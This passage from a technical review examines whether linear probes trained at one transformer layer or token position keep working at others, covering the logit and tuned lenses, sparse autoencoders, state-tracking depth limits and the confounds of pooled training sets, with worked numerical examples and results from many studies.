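When a probe trained at layer 20 fails at layer 5, the score of a probe trained and tested at layer 5 (the native score) shows whether the fact is missing there or encoded differently. In Othello-GPT, native scores showed that the board state was still incomplete at layer 3, while after layer 7 its encoding had changed.

Two probes can each score well at the layer they were trained on and still detect different facts. An early probe may predict the label from something correlated with it, such as the topic of the text. Its failure at later layers would then look like a change of format.

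### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The best-measured case of transfer across layers involves a language model's prediction of the next token. After a final rescaling, the output layer computes a weighted sum of the activation for each token in the vocabulary, so it works like a large set of linear probes. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this output layer unchanged to earlier activations:

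logits = LayerNorm(h)·W

Here W is the output weight matrix and LayerNorm is the rescaling step. So the logit lens is a transfer test whose probe always comes from the last layer.

The logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to its intermediate states, works reasonably well on GPT-2, but Belrose and colleagues found that it fails on several other models. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top guess in more than half the layers was often the token the model had just received. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it also systematically favoured some tokens, and its average prediction over a corpus differed from the model's own average by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of two Pythia models differed by only 0.0068 bits, even though one model was 75 times the size of the other.

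The tuned lens, from 2023, adds a linear correction for each layer:

logits = LayerNorm(A·h + b)·W

For the tuned lens, Belrose and colleagues fitted a matrix A and a vector b so that the resulting prediction matched the model's own final prediction. The vector corrects the average, while the matrix can correct scale and rotation. This removed most of the bias and gave better predictions than the logit lens at every depth. The same matrix serves a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens or more, so it cannot be tailored to a single token. But because A is fitted to the model's final output, it may also reproduce some of the later layers' computation, so an accurate tuned lens does not prove that the early layer held the same prediction in different coordinates.

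Belrose and colleagues applied each layer's correction at every other layer of Pythia 12B to see how quickly the format changes. The resulting rise in loss, which they call the transfer penalty, was low overall, especially between nearby layers. It tended to be higher when the covariance matrices of the two layers' activations were less similar, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between penalty and similarity. They call the change in how layers represent features "representational drift". The drift with depth was smooth once they removed two coordinates with extreme values, which first appear at layer 4.

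The penalty was asymmetric. Corrections from layer 5 onward did worse on the first few layers than corrections from those early layers did on later ones, which the paper links to the two extreme coordinates. The way the penalty is calculated may also contribute, because it subtracts the correction's loss at its own layer instead of the native loss at the test layer. Suppose the same correction is ideal at layers 3 and 30, but the loss is 4 at layer 3 and 3 at layer 30 because layer 3 contains less information. Moving the correction from layer 30 to layer 3 then gives a penalty of +1, and moving it the other way gives −1, even though the format is identical. Subtracting the native loss at the test layer would give zero in both directions.

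### The late turn towards the output

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained tuned lenses for eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters to study where the format changes. At each layer, they found the directions that the lens's correction altered most and compared them with those of the next layer. The similarity between adjacent layers rose over the first 20% of the depth, stayed nearly level for the next 59% and fell over the last 21%.

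In the last phase, layers add vectors that are up to ten times as long and concentrated in fewer directions. The logit lens's top token matched the model's final prediction at 30 to 50% of positions in this phase, up from 3 to 10% in the middle phase. The tuned lens had already reached about 56% in the middle phase, so much of the prediction was available before the network converted it to the form the output layer uses. The last phase takes up roughly the same number of layers in shallow and deep models.

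The level middle phase does not prove that the network keeps state in one fixed format. Lombardo and colleagues defined their phases by the similarity between neighbouring layers, and small rotations between neighbours can add up over many layers. Their method also picks out the directions that need the most correction, so it might miss a fact already written in its final form.

Changes of scale and offset seem to explain only part of the logit lens's failures. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, studied simple word tasks, such as naming a country's capital, in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Correcting the scale and offset of each coordinate reduced the squared error between activations and those of the final layer by 2.8% in Gemma-2, 10.8% in Llama 3.1 and 24.9% in Mistral. In 14 combinations of task and model, the logit lens rarely found the answer at any layer,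 although adding a vector to the residual stream could make the model produce it. The corrections made the answer readable in only one of the 14.

In a closely overlapping set of ten cases, a nonlinear probe recovered the answer in five. Nadaf concludes that the network encoded those answers nonlinearly. But a linear code in another direction would have given the same results, because correcting each coordinate separately cannot undo a rotation, and Nadaf did not train an ordinary linear probe.

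### How far directions turn

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) measured directions for 17 concepts, such as sentiment and negation, in 29 language models. Each direction runs from the average activation on sentences without the concept to the average on sentences with it. Henry divided each model's depth into regions around the layers where the concept was easiest to separate. The cosine similarity between the directions at the start and end of a region averaged 0.285.

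Estimation error explains little of this. Two directions computed from separate halves of the data at the same layer had a cosine of about 0.97. Henry measured this where the concept was clearest, so estimates at the start of a region are probably noisier, but the gap is large. The exact figure depends on how one divides the network, since directions turn further in longer regions. The cosine between the end of a region and the next layer averaged 0.83, so the directions keep turning, but more slowly.

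These results do not show how well a frozen probe would perform. If a network kept the original signal and added a perpendicular one 3.4 times as strong, the cosine would be 0.285 and the old probe would lose none of its signal. Applying each direction unchanged at the other layers would show whether the network kept the original signal or replaced it.

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) found that directions meant to make four language models take more or fewer risks turn across layers in a similar way. The cosine between a direction and its counterpart two layers away was about 0.5, and at eight layers away it was close to chance. This fits a steady change, since a cosine that halves every two layers would fall to 0.06 after eight. One type of direction, built from descriptions of risk-taking personas, still had a cosine of 0.4 to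 0.5 after 14 to 16 layers.

Directions that were similar to each other in one layer also tended to be similar in other layers, which is the pattern a shared rotation would produce. Comparisons between directions within a layer can therefore be stable across layers even if every direction changes.

### A preference probe across layers

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* reports both the cosines and the transfer scores for one fact, how strongly a model prefers a task. The researchers repeatedly asked Gemma-3-27B to choose between two tasks, such as a maths problem and a story, and used the choices to give each task a preference score. They then trained linear probes at 20 of the model's 62 layers to predict this score. The probes used the model's activations at the token that ends the user's message, which contained only that task.

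The correlation between the native probes' predictions and the true scores was already about 0.6 at layer 2, rose to 0.825 at layer 32 and declined slowly towards layer 59. From these correlations alone, the preference seems to become gradually clearer and then persist.

The probes' weights fell into two loose groups, one from layers 2 to 17 and the other from layers 29 to 59. Within the later group, the cosine similarity between two probes' weights was at least 0.5, and at least 0.8 for adjacent tested layers. Weights from the early group were nearly perpendicular to those from the later one.

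The transfer matrix has the same pattern. From about layer 26 onward, a frozen probe from any of these layers did almost as well on another layer as that layer's native probe. Transfer between early and late layers was poor in both directions. The researchers describe a single axis that stays stable across most of the network, although layers 26 to 59 make up only slightly more than half of the network.

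The late layers agree better than their lowest cosines suggest. If noise were equal in all directions, a probe at 60° to the best one would have a correlation of about 0.58 where the native probe has 0.82, but the measured scores stayed close to the native probe's. Some of the differences in weights may come from the training data, since refitting the layer 32 probe without one of its five data sources gave cosines as low as 0.71 with the original.

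The early family may not represent preference at all. At layer 32, the researchers repeatedly removed the probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probes still predicted scores well on familiar topics but did much worse on topics left out of training. Several directions therefore carry topic-specific clues to the scores, but only the original one generalised. A layer 2 probe could rely on similar clues, such as words that mark a request as harmful. Until the early probes are tested on unseen topics, the poor transfer between the two families is only weak evidence that a single preference code changed direction between layers.

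The token position mattered less. The researchers compared the token that ends the user's message, the token that names the assistant's role, and the last token before the reply. Native scores at the best layers differed by less than 0.01 in Gemma, and late probes pointed in much the same direction at all three tokens. These tokens are nearly adjacent and are the same in every prompt, so this is an easy test of stability across positions. Averaging the activations over the task's own tokens gave visibly lower scores.

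### One dictionary for all layers

A probe needs labels, so it can test the stability of only the facts a researcher has thought of. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers usually train one sparse autoencoder per layer, but Lawson and colleagues trained a single one on the activations from all layers, allowing 32 active dictionary entries per activation. If a fact keeps the same direction across layers, its entry should become active at some layer and stay active at later ones for the same token.

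Across ten million tokens, many entries appeared at a wide range of layers. A typical entry's spread across layers was 54 to 88% of the spread for all entries together, and was generally greater in larger models. For a single token, however, an entry was usually active at only one layer, and its spread was about 1 to 10% of its overall spread.

If each layer had a separate format, each dictionary entry would be active at the same single layer for every token. Lawson and colleagues found entries that are active at different layers for different tokens, though at only a few layers for any one token. This is better evidence that layers share directions than that signals persist across layers.

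The dictionary may also miss signals that persist across layers. It rescales the activations and then keeps only the 32 strongest entries, so an unchanged component can drop out as the residual stream grows, even though a frozen probe might still detect it. Running probes and the dictionary on the same model and fact would show how often this happens. The two studies also used different models. Lawson and colleagues worked mainly with Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, far smaller than the Gemma model in the preference study.

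Applying the tuned lens before the dictionary spread entries over somewhat more layers for a single token, but over fewer layers across the whole dataset, where the share fell to about 40%. Most entries still did not last across layers, although correcting for drift should have made them last longer if changing coordinates were the main obstacle.

Other dictionary methods find features that persist more across layers. *fmxcoders* (2026) cites work on per-layer dictionaries in which features keep nearly identical directions over many consecutive layers. A crosscoder gives each entry a separate direction at every layer, so it can track a feature whose direction changes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes crosscoder entries that remain substantial across most layers while their directions drift. A dictionary with one fixed direction per entry would tend to split such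 a feature into several, each spanning only a few layers.

### When a state is written and read

A block of high scores in a layer matrix shows where a probe can decode a fact in a compatible format, but not when the network uses the fact. In the preference study, the block runs to layer 59, but altering the activations had its effects in much earlier layers.

In one experiment, researchers added the probe's direction to one task's tokens and subtracted it from the other's. This changed the model's choice most at layers 17 to 26 and had little effect above layer 35.

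In another experiment, the researchers showed the model the same two tasks in the opposite order and copied its activation at the end of that message into the original run. At layers up to 24, the copy almost never changed which task the model chose. At layers 28 to 34, it changed the choice more than half the time, and at layer 35 the effect nearly vanished.

This window and the block start at roughly the same layer, which suggests that the model writes its choice at that token around layers 25 to 27, but they end at different layers. By layer 35, the rest of the network had apparently copied the information it used from the token, yet the preference stayed decodable for more than 20 further layers. This is expected if a signal remains in the residual stream until something cancels it.

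The match at the start is only suggestive, because the two experiments did not measure quite the same thing. The probes predicted the model's preference for a single task, whereas the copied activation contained all the information at that token, including which position to choose. When the researchers replaced both tasks with unrelated ones, the copy still changed the choice about 31% of the time, compared with 84% for the original tasks.

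Where a block starts also depends on which tokens a researcher tests. The network may have computed the fact earlier at another token and then copied it over, and in some networks the layer where the state is complete gets deeper with each token.

A long block of layers also does not mean that the network depends on the probe's direction. Removing that direction from every token left 98 to 99% of choices unchanged, even at layer 23, where adding it had the strongest effect. Removing random directions left only 75 to 96% unchanged. It is unclear why removing a random direction out of 5,376 dimensions should change more choices than removing the preference direction, and until this is explained, the comparison can't support a conclusion about what the model uses instead.

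## Failures that do not come from a changed format

A frozen probe can fail at a new token even if the network writes state in one format throughout the sequence. The state may lie at a deeper layer there, or the network may never have computed it at that token. In both cases a native probe at the same point also fails, which gives the researcher some evidence that a changed format may not be the cause. Other causes leave the native probe's score high. The network may have stored a different answer, or the token may serve another purpose, so the native probe picks up something else.

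### State at increasing depth

Suppose each state depends on the previous state and the newest token, as a board depends on the previous board and the latest move. Attention at layer 5 can fetch only what the first four layers have produced at earlier positions. If the state after move 10 is complete at layer 4, the network can first use it for move 11 at layer 5, so the state after move 11 is complete at layer 5 at the earliest. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) concludes that each new state must be at a deeper layer than the last, until the network runs out of layers. A probe fixed at layer 4 would then fail at move 11 even if the format stayed the same.

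The same limit affects the network itself. Mozer and colleagues give the example of a text in which a man takes his fishing pole and drives to "the bank". They cite work by Lepori and colleagues in which the shallow layers of Gemma 2 held a mixture of the word's two meanings, and only deep layers resolved it to the river bank. The shallow layers at later tokens cannot use the resolved meaning. In one example, a 2025 model recommended footwear for a river bank and then said that the bank very probably had a cash machine.

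A network can sometimes compute a whole chain of updates without using a layer for each one, because the chain reduces to a simple function of the tokens. For example, a Sudoku row contains a 7 if any earlier token placed one there. A network can check this at the same depth at every step, which fits the stable block of layers in the Sudoku model. For other chains, a network can combine updates in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on, so the depth grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. Othello-GPT must also use some shortcut, since it has 8 layers and tracks most of the board over 59 moves.

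In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) predicted what probes would find under two ways of tracking an arrangement of objects. They trained language models on sequences of 100 reshuffles of three or five objects, and the models had to give the arrangement after every reshuffle. If a network applied the reshuffles one at a time, it would complete one more arrangement per layer, so a probe at layer 6 would be right at about 6% of positions. If it combined neighbouring reshuffles instead, layer ℓ would hold the joint effect of the last 2^ℓ of them, and a probe at layer 6 would be right at about 64% of positions.

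In the trained models, probe accuracy rose roughly exponentially with depth, and longer sequences became decodable at deeper layers. Both results match the pairwise scheme. The researchers found no evidence of step-by-step simulation.

A network can also compute two facts about one state at different depths. In early layers, some of the models computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, for sequences of all lengths. With three objects, this narrows the six possible arrangements to three, and probes at about the second layer gave the correct one a probability of one third. Computing the exact arrangement took more layers, and the number of layers needed grew with sequence length.

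### Testing every position and layer together

These probes were native to their layers, so they cannot show whether the format stays the same. Suppose that it does, and that a network using the pairwise scheme also writes partial results in that format. A researcher trains a probe at layer 2 after four random reshuffles of three objects, freezes it and applies it everywhere else:

| Tested after | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
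|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 reshuffles | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 reshuffles | 17% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 reshuffles | 17% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| 16 reshuffles | 17% | 17% | 17% | 100% |

After eight reshuffles, the probe fails at layer 2 but works at layer 3. Someone who tested only layer 2 would wrongly conclude that the format changed between four and eight reshuffles. If the format had changed with position, the probe would fail at all four layers after eight reshuffles, while a native probe at layer 3 would succeed.

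After eight reshuffles, layer 2 holds the combined effect of the last four, and the probe decodes that effect correctly. It still scores only 17%, the same as guessing among six arrangements, because the first four reshuffles were random and so the effect of the last four matches the true arrangement only one time in six. Relabelling the examples with the effect of the last four reshuffles would bring the score back to 100%.

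The full control is a transfer matrix over every combination of position and layer, which for this small grid means 16 probes and 256 scores. Training the probes takes most of the compute, since applying a linear probe requires only one weighted sum. Kniazev and Fijalkow covered part of such a grid by repeating their position test at several layers.

Testing a probe from layer 2 after four reshuffles at layer 3 after eight changes both the layer and the position, so a difference between layers could be mistaken for an effect of position. The researcher should therefore also test the probe at layer 3 after four reshuffles. If it works there but fails at layer 3 after eight, where a probe trained at that layer and position succeeds, the change in position caused the failure. The researcher should also use the training sequences to choose the best test layer, because picking the highest of many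 test scores makes transfer look better than it is.

A real network may have no single layer that is deep enough for every position, as layer 4 is in the table, and still suitable for probing, so probing one layer may not replace the grid. The deepest layers may already be converting the state into a prediction, and the longest sequences may need more layers than the network has. Depth is therefore another possible reason why the probes on Othello-GPT do worse late in the game.

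A state can also seem to appear only in late layers because earlier layers store the quantities used to compute it. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) describes transformers that track the combined effect of a sequence of two symbols, r and s. At the input to the last block, linear readouts recovered running counts of the symbols almost perfectly, with different directions at odd and even positions. Probes could not decode whether those counts were odd or even until the final layer. No single threshold separates odd from even numbers, so a linear probe for oddness fails even where the count itself is perfectly linear. Replacing the activations at earlier odd positions changed the output as expected from the counts, which shows that the model was using the counts. A researcher who probed only for the final state would have found nothing to transfer between most layers.

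### State that the network never computed there

A transformer doesn't have to carry a state forward, because attention gives it access to the original input at every step. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained small networks to read a number of items and then produce the same number of responses. Recurrent networks kept one count that rose with each item and fell with each response. Two-layer transformers recomputed what they needed from the input tokens at each step, in effect adding 1 for every item and subtracting 1 for every response. The paper also proves that transformers with too few attention layers cannot rely on a cumulative state, which is another instance of the depth limit.

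In the plain version of this task, the token's position determines the count during the first phase, and transformers with rotary position encoding partly relied on position. Grant and colleagues inserted blank tokens at random so that position no longer determined the count. A count probe trained on the plain version could also have learned position. If it did, its failure on sequences with blanks would not be evidence about the format of the count.

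Language models seem to postpone the work in a similar way when they read about objects in boxes. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses short texts that list the contents of seven boxes, describe objects being added, removed or moved, and end with a query such as "Box 1 contains the". The researchers trained three kinds of linear probes on the final "the" at each layer of CodeLlama-13B. The first predicted where each of 100 possible objects was, the second only whether an object was in the queried box, and the third whether the text had mentioned the object.

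On mentioned objects, the probes for all locations stayed below 30% accuracy, where chance is about 12%. The probes for the queried box reached nearly 90%, and the probes for mentions were also highly accurate. The researchers also tried the other query tokens and the full stop before the query, but "the" gave the best results. They conclude that the model does not update a representation of all the boxes as it reads, and instead gathers the relevant information once the query identifies a box. The larger Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

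A probe trained on the final "the" would therefore probably fail at an earlier token such as the box number in "Remove the jar from Box 2", without any change of format. To see whether the contents of a box could be decoded there, Tang and colleagues trained native probes on the box numbers. Their results for CodeLlama-13B also show how misleading accuracy can be. Recall is the share of the objects in the box that the probes found, and precision is the share of their "present" answers that were right:

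| Token | Accuracy on mentioned objects | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box number in an operation | 88% | 29% | 13% |
| Box number in the query | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| "the" at the end of the query | 89% | 63% | 57% |

Recall and precision show that the contents of the boxes are moderately decodable at the final "the" and barely decodable at the box numbers in operations. Accuracy alone makes the two positions look equally informative. With seven boxes, a mentioned object is in any given box only about one time in seven, so a probe that always answered "absent" would be right about 86% of the time.

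The low scores at the box numbers come from probes that Tang and colleagues trained only on the last layer, so the contents might have been decodable in the middle layers. Probing a grid of positions and layers would test this. Other probes give some indirect evidence about it. Around layers 5 to 10, the tokens of an operation carry a mark showing that it adds or removes the object it names, but these marks do not accumulate from one operation to the next.

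Erasing the mark at a removed object's token could bring the object back into the model's answer, but erasing it at the box number did not. The mark therefore seems to belong to the object and not to the combination of object and box. If so, an instruction to remove a hat from Box 0 should also affect whether the model lists a hat in Box 3. The models' mistakes fit this account. CodeLlama-13B left out such an object 84% of the time, and Llama-3.1-70B did so 49%.

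These models are poor at the task, however. With the prompt used for the probes, CodeLlama-13B listed a box's full contents correctly less than a quarter of the time, so the results do not rule out a running state in a model that tracks boxes well. Training may also matter, because models trained on reshuffles must give the arrangement after every step, and a game model needs the board to predict each legal move. A model reading about boxes needs their contents only when asked about them. Tang and colleagues suggest another reason: the box texts name the objects outright, so a model can look them up later.

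The control is to train a native probe at each test token and every layer, and to score it with a measure that stays reliable when positives are rare, such as AUC or precision and recall together. The probe for mentions is also useful, because its success shows that the training procedure can recover facts about the objects.

### An answer that changed

Lampinen and colleagues trained a factuality probe on Gemma 3. After a long conversation, the probe still worked on science questions but reversed on questions about the conversation's own topic. For each question, the researchers gave the model both possible answers in turn and applied the probe at the "Yes" or "No" token. They subtracted the non-factual answer's score from the factual answer's and added up the differences. A shift that affects both scores equally cancels in the subtraction, so it cannot explain the reversal, where the total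 was negative.

The probe's training data makes the reversal more surprising. A probe fitted on questions asked without earlier conversation reversed as soon as a prompt declared "opposite day" and gave a few examples. Such a probe might detect the answer the model is expected to give rather than the true one. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the training set, so the direction had to separate true from false answers under both conditions. The new probe still reversed after a conversation about consciousness and another about chakras (spiritual energy centres). The probe fitted without opposite-day examples gave similar results.

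In the formula h = m + s·a·u + ε, reversing the stored answer s changes the activation in the same way as reversing the direction u, so no probe can distinguish the two from the activation alone. The network's later behaviour can show which one occurred. If the format reverses and the later layers adjust for the change, the output stays correct. This happens in Othello-GPT, where the code for black and white changes sign at every move and the predicted moves remain legal. If the later layers treat the direction as they did before, a reversed activation should produce the opposite answer.

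Gemma's own answers changed along with the probe's scores:

| Questions | Correct with no earlier conversation | Correct after the conversation on that topic |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

On general factual questions, the model was right 99% of the time at first and 95% after either conversation. These results are better explained by a change in the stored answer than by a change in format. The same is true of the results from a scripted debate between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious. The factuality scores swung back and forth with the side the model was taking. Science-fiction stories on similar topics had much less effect.

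In one experiment, Lampinen and colleagues found a direction at the token just before the answer that made the model say "yes" more often when they added it to the activations. After the chakras conversation, the same addition made the model say "no" more often on chakras questions. The later layers apparently responded to that direction differently, which is closer to a change of format than to a changed answer. But the factuality probe used a different direction at a different token, and the effect of adding the "yes" direction did not reverse in the consciousness conversation. The researchers also acknowledge that they measured factuality after the answer, so they could not test whether it helped to produce that answer. A changed answer remains the better explanation of the probe's reversal, though it is not the only possible one.

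Other studies suggest that the effect varies in degree. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), giving a model a persona with a historically different worldview shifted its internal representation of truth only partway. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) reports that a single instruction to adopt a viewpoint rearranges the relations among many representations, so the effect is hard to describe as a change to a single answer.

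Games are easier to judge because the rules determine what is on E5, whatever the network has computed. For "Do you experience qualia?", a researcher has to decide whether the right label is the truth, the answer the model gave earlier or the answer that suits its current role. Even in a game, a network may miss a capture and store the wrong colour in an unchanged format. Researchers can check for this by scoring the frozen probe against both the true state and the model's own answer or move. If the two differ and the probe matches the model's answer or move, this suggests that the content has changed. Researchers can also test the probe at the same tokens on facts that the conversation should not affect, like the science questions.

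### A token with a different role

A native probe can also score well at a token by learning something narrower than its label suggests. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (*A Bag of Concepts?*, 2026) studied whether language models represent who does what to whom. "The doctor treated the nurse" and "The nurse treated the doctor" contain the same words, so a probe cannot tell whether the doctor is acting just from which words appear. The researchers tested Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma 3 models on three word pairs (doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger).

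At the last token of the sentence, probes were 97.5 to 98.9% accurate when the training and test sentences used the same word pairs. Probes trained on two pairs and tested on the third were only 28.3% accurate, well below the 50% expected from guessing. At the token for the person in question, such as "doctor", probes tested on a new pair were 59.4 to 64.4% accurate.

The activation at "doctor" represents the person whose role the probe has to identify, and any noun can name the one who acts. But the activation at the last token has to represent the whole sentence. A probe trained there can succeed by learning what is typical of sentences in which doctors treat nurses, which may not help it with sentences about drivers and passengers.

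This explains a drop to 50% but not a score below it. Dawlah and colleagues attribute the reversal to the probing set-up, because it also appeared when they trained on selected parts of the activation. A score of about this size would result if the three pairs shared a direction but one had the opposite sign, which could happen because it is arbitrary which person in a pair counts as the target. A probe trained on the two matching pairs would score 0% on the reversed pair. When either matching pair is held out, the two training pairs would cancel and the probe would score about 50%, making the average over the three held-out pairs about 33%. Reporting the score for each held-out pair would test this conjecture.

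The scores at the person's own token are better than they look, because the most a probe could be expected to reach there on such sentences is 75%. "The doctor treated the nurse" and "The doctor was treated by the nurse" are identical up to "doctor", so a causal transformer has the same activation there in both. The probe therefore has to guess when the person comes first, and would reach 75% only if it were always right when the person came second. The measured scores cover 38 to 58% of the distance from guessing to that ceiling. Still, a probe limited to 16 random directions reached 71.3% on Qwen, compared with 59.4% for the full activation, so the full probe had probably learned details of the training words.

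The study did not move probes from one token to the other, but it shows that researchers should test a probe on new words at the token where it was trained before testing it at another. If the probe fails on new words at its own token, its failure elsewhere is not evidence of how the format varies with position. The comparison between positions should then use tokens that have the same role, such as the last token of each chess move or the same noun in successive sentences.

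Even at tokens of the same kind, a network can have more to compute as the preceding text grows. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split ordinary words in two, such as "table" into "ta" and "ble", and studied how language models recombine the pieces. They counted a split as successful if, near the end of the network, the activation at the second piece closely resembled that of the intact word. Their probe used the difference between the average activations for successful and failed splits.

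At layer 2 of Llama 2 7B, the probe had an AUC of 0.94 on words presented alone and 0.91 when applied unchanged to other words inside Wikipedia sentences. In deeper layers it did much worse than probes trained on words in sentences, which stayed accurate. The researchers found the same decline in all 12 models they tested. The AUC fell below 0.7 in three models and stayed above 0.8 in two.

Busigin and Pinter attribute the decline to the information the token carries. At layer 2, the second piece has mostly combined with the first, and in deeper layers it also takes in information from the rest of the sentence. If that information were only noise, the native probes should have done worse too. Either the direction that separates successes from failures had changed, or the sentence added information about which splits would succeed. The second possibility has some support, since native probes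 did slightly better on words in sentences than on words alone (0.97 against 0.94 at layer 2).

Moving from isolated words to sentences changes both the position and the amount of context. Training a probe on words that follow 20 tokens of text and testing it on words that follow 200 would be a cleaner test of position, especially if the preceding text were otherwise similar. A probe trained on isolated words and sentences together might work on both, but that would not show that the network uses the same format for both.

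## Training on pooled positions

A probe that fails at a new position often works there once the researcher adds examples from that position to its training set. This is useful for building detectors, but it weakens the test of whether the network keeps state in one format, because the probe is no longer tested at positions missing from its training set.

"Pooling" can mean two things. A pooled training set keeps every position as a separate example, so a 59-move Othello game supplies 59 activations, each labelled with the board after its move. A mean-pooled activation is the average of a sequence's N activations, h̄ = (h₁ + … + h_N)/N, so each sequence gives one example.

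The research group EleutherAI, in a blog post on probe design, separates probes trained token by token from probes trained on an average or on the last token. Other usage is looser. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) averages the activations and then applies the probe, while *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "mean pooling" for scoring every token and averaging the scores. For a linear probe these come to the same thing, provided the averaging happens before the sigmoid:

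w·h̄ + b = average of (w·hₜ + b)

What matters for a test of format is which activations the researcher used to fit w and b.

### How one probe can fit two codes

Suppose a network encodes the state of one square along u₁ at one position and along u₂ at another. The signal is three times as strong as the noise (a/σ = 3), and the noise is equal in all directions. If the average activation is the same at both positions and the classes are equally common, the best single probe for examples pooled from both positions points along u₁ + u₂.

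If u₂ is the opposite of u₁, their sum is zero and the pooled probe has no direction to use. This is why linear probes for black and white discs in Othello did not exceed 75% accuracy. If the two directions are perpendicular, a probe along u₁ + u₂ gets a signal of a/√2 at each position and is accurate Φ(3/√2), or 98.3%, of the time, even though a frozen probe from either position does no better than chance at the other.

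| Angle between the codes | Frozen probe from the other position | Probe on the pooled training set | Probe on the average of the two activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 60° | 93.3% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| 90° | 50.0% | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| 120° | 6.7% | 93.3% | 98.3% |
| 150° | 0.5% | 78.1% | 86.4% |
| 180° | 0.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

When a/σ is 3, a pooled probe on K mutually perpendicular codes has an accuracy of Φ(3/√K). For nine codes, that is 84%, and it rises to 99.96% if a/σ is 10. High pooled accuracy therefore shows that one readout works at all the training positions, but it doesn't show that the network uses one code. Half of the squared strength of two perpendicular codes lies along their sum, but that holds for any two perpendicular directions and requires no coordination by the network.

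Reversing the labels at one of the two positions and refitting the probe can tell these cases apart. With perpendicular codes, the new probe points along u₁ − u₂ and is again 98.3% accurate. With a shared code, the relabelled examples cancel out the others and accuracy falls to 50%.

Parthasarathy, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Time-invariant working memory representations in the presence of code-morphing*, ran a similar control on brain recordings. Two monkeys had to remember which of seven locations they had seen, and a distractor appeared halfway through the wait. Decoders trained on prefrontal activity from before the distractor were significantly less accurate on activity from after it, and vice versa. The researchers then looked for a few directions along which activity from the two periods overlapped. Decoders limited to these directions were 68% accurate before the distractor and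 70% after it, close to the 70% and 71% for the full activity. They also transferred between the periods without a significant loss of accuracy.

When the researchers shuffled the locations in the second period relative to the first, the same search found only directions with little information about the memory, and decoders still did not transfer. The search alone therefore could not have produced the shared readout. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard method, also gave a readout that worked in both periods, but the average activity for each location shifted significantly between the periods along its directions. The researchers expect that readout to fail if the animals had to remember locations more precisely.

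### What averaging hides

Averaging the activations hides a change of format even better than pooling the training set does, as the last column of the table shows. With N perpendicular codes, the averaged signal has length a/√N. If the noise is independent across positions, its standard deviation also shrinks to σ/√N, so the signal-to-noise ratio remains 3. A probe on the average of nine activations would be 99.9% accurate, compared with 84% for one trained on the pooled set. The real advantage is probably smaller because neighbouring tokens share much of their context, and it would disappear if the noise were identical at all nine positions.

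Averaging also requires a fact that stays the same throughout the sequence, such as the topic of a document. If E5 is black after 40 of a game's 59 moves and white after the other 19, the average contains 36% of the full signal for "black", whatever the colour at the end. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) argues that pooling recovers signal that no single position retains. That is a good reason to use pooling for prediction, but it also means that a probe that works on averages may not work at any single position.

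### A whole board is harder to fit

These calculations concern one fact, but a probe for E5 also has to filter out the other 63 squares, whose codes would change with token position too. Othello-GPT's residual stream has 512 dimensions, enough for eight sets of 64 perpendicular directions. If the network used a new, unrelated set of directions after each of 59 moves, the codes would overlap heavily, and a pooled probe for a yes-or-no fact about each square would be right only about 65% of the time, however strong the signal.

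Nanda and colleagues trained probes on all moves together, with discs labelled as "mine" or "yours", and reached 99.6% accuracy. This is strong evidence that the network does not use a new format at every move, but it could still use a few formats, such as one for the opening and another for the endgame.

### Position as a shortcut

A pooled training set also lets the probe use position to predict the label. Suppose a square is occupied in 20% of games at an early move and in 80% at a late one. A probe that detects only whether the move is early or late gets 80% accuracy and an AUC of 0.80 on the pooled examples. Among examples from the same move, its AUC is 0.5, so it cannot tell whether the square is occupied.

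Activations often contain information about token position, which a probe trained on pooled positions can use. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) fitted linear probes to 12,800 tokens from 100 passages. From the residual stream at layer 12, the probes identified which of 16 position ranges a token was in 37% of the time, compared with 6% by chance.

Early in a chess game, a token's position in the game record is mostly enough to reconstruct the board, because few pieces have moved. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) give this explanation for a result in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. They tried to reconstruct boards using a sparse autoencoder on the first layer of a chess model, where linear probes find very little board state. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, was 0.52 when they counted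 pieces on their starting squares and 0.01 when they left them out.

The shortcut explains little of the probes' success on the same model's sixth layer, where F1 fell only from 0.99 to 0.98 when the researchers left out empty squares and the initial placement. It matters more for some other facts. On a network with random weights, linear probes reached an F1 of 0.89 for whether the player to move could still castle and 0.85 for whether that player had a queen, but 0.00 for whether the player was in check. The researchers note that probes on a random network can score high when a fact correlates with the move number or surface patterns, such as the characters that record castling.

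### Anchor tokens in chess

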